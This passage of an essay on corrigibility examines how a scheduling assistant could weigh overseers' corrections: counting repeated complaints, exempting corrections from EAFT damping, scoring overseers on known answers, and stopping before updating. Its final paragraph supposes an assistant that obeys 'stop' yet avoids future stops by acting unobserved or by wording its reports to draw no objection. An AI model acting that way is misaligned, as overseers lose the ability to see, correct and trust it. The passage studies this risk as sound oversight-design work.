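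The floor guarantees that a persistent overseer will eventually persuade the assistant, even if the overseer is mistaken or is an impostor using a stolen password. Authentication establishes who sent a message but not whether it is true. If one person repeats a misunderstanding seven times, the assistant should not treat it as seven pieces of evidence. A better rule might count one person's repeated complaints once and give full weight only to complaints from different people.

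In training, an equivalent rule would exempt verified corrections from damping. Since EAFT suppresses corrections to a confident model, a developer could use the standard loss for demonstrations that an overseer has marked as corrections and keep EAFT for the rest. The exempted corrections might cause more forgetting, so the developer would need to test the model's other abilities afterwards.

### Testing overseers on known answers

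The assistant could instead judge an overseer on cases where it knows the right answer from something other than its own opinion. Suppose the company mixes ten such cases into the overseer's work, and the overseer gets them all right. Someone answering at random would do that once in 1,024 attempts, so the assistant's trust in the overseer rises from 80% to 99.98%. A single complaint from the overseer then lowers the assistant's belief that moving meetings is fine from 99% to about 1%.

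That drop is too large for a real overseer, because the model still assumes that a reliable person never makes mistakes. If a long record showed that the overseer was right 98% of the time, one complaint would lower the belief to 67%, still a much bigger drop than the one to 92%. The test removes the circularity in the trust model, because the assistant no longer uses its belief about an action to decide whether to trust someone's verdict on it.

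The method needs answers that are beyond dispute. Von Sydow and colleagues note that an outcome-based estimate treats its outcomes as certain, although they too rest on observations that could be wrong. The problem is more basic for a value learner, because a company can check whether an overseer correctly spotted a double-booked meeting, but not whether a user is right to mind having it moved. Tests can show that a person reads the records carefully, tells the truth and doesn't answer at random, but they are weaker evidence of the person's judgement on new or difficult questions, where corrections matter most.

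### Stopping first and learning later

The remaining proposal separates what the assistant does from what it believes. When an overseer says "stop", the assistant stops at once, whether or not it agrees. It works out how much to change its estimate only after it has stopped. It can be 92% sure that the overseer is mistaken and still not move the meeting.

Delay lets the assistant learn better, because it can ask what the objection was, as a robot can when it cannot explain a push, or bring in a second reviewer. If the reviewers are independent, a second "wrong" would lower its belief to 55% and a third to 12%. If the others disagree with the first, the assistant can resume and has lost only some time. It also no longer needs a high learning rate to be safe, because one mistaken or forged complaint can halt it for a while without changing what it has learned.

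Stopping also has drawbacks. By the earlier figures, overseers would wrongly halt about 10% of the assistant's good actions. An impersonator could keep the assistant from doing anything useful by halting it. Stopping is also dangerous in some tasks, so designers have to decide beforehand how the assistant can stop safely.

The rule must also require the assistant to keep its actions visible to the overseer and leave the means of stopping it intact. An assistant that obeys every "stop" but remains 92% sure that it was right has a reason to avoid being stopped next time. It could move meetings when nobody is reviewing its work, or describe the move in a way that attracts no objection. The off-switch game was meant to remove this incentive, which remains if the rule only requires the assistant to obey the command.
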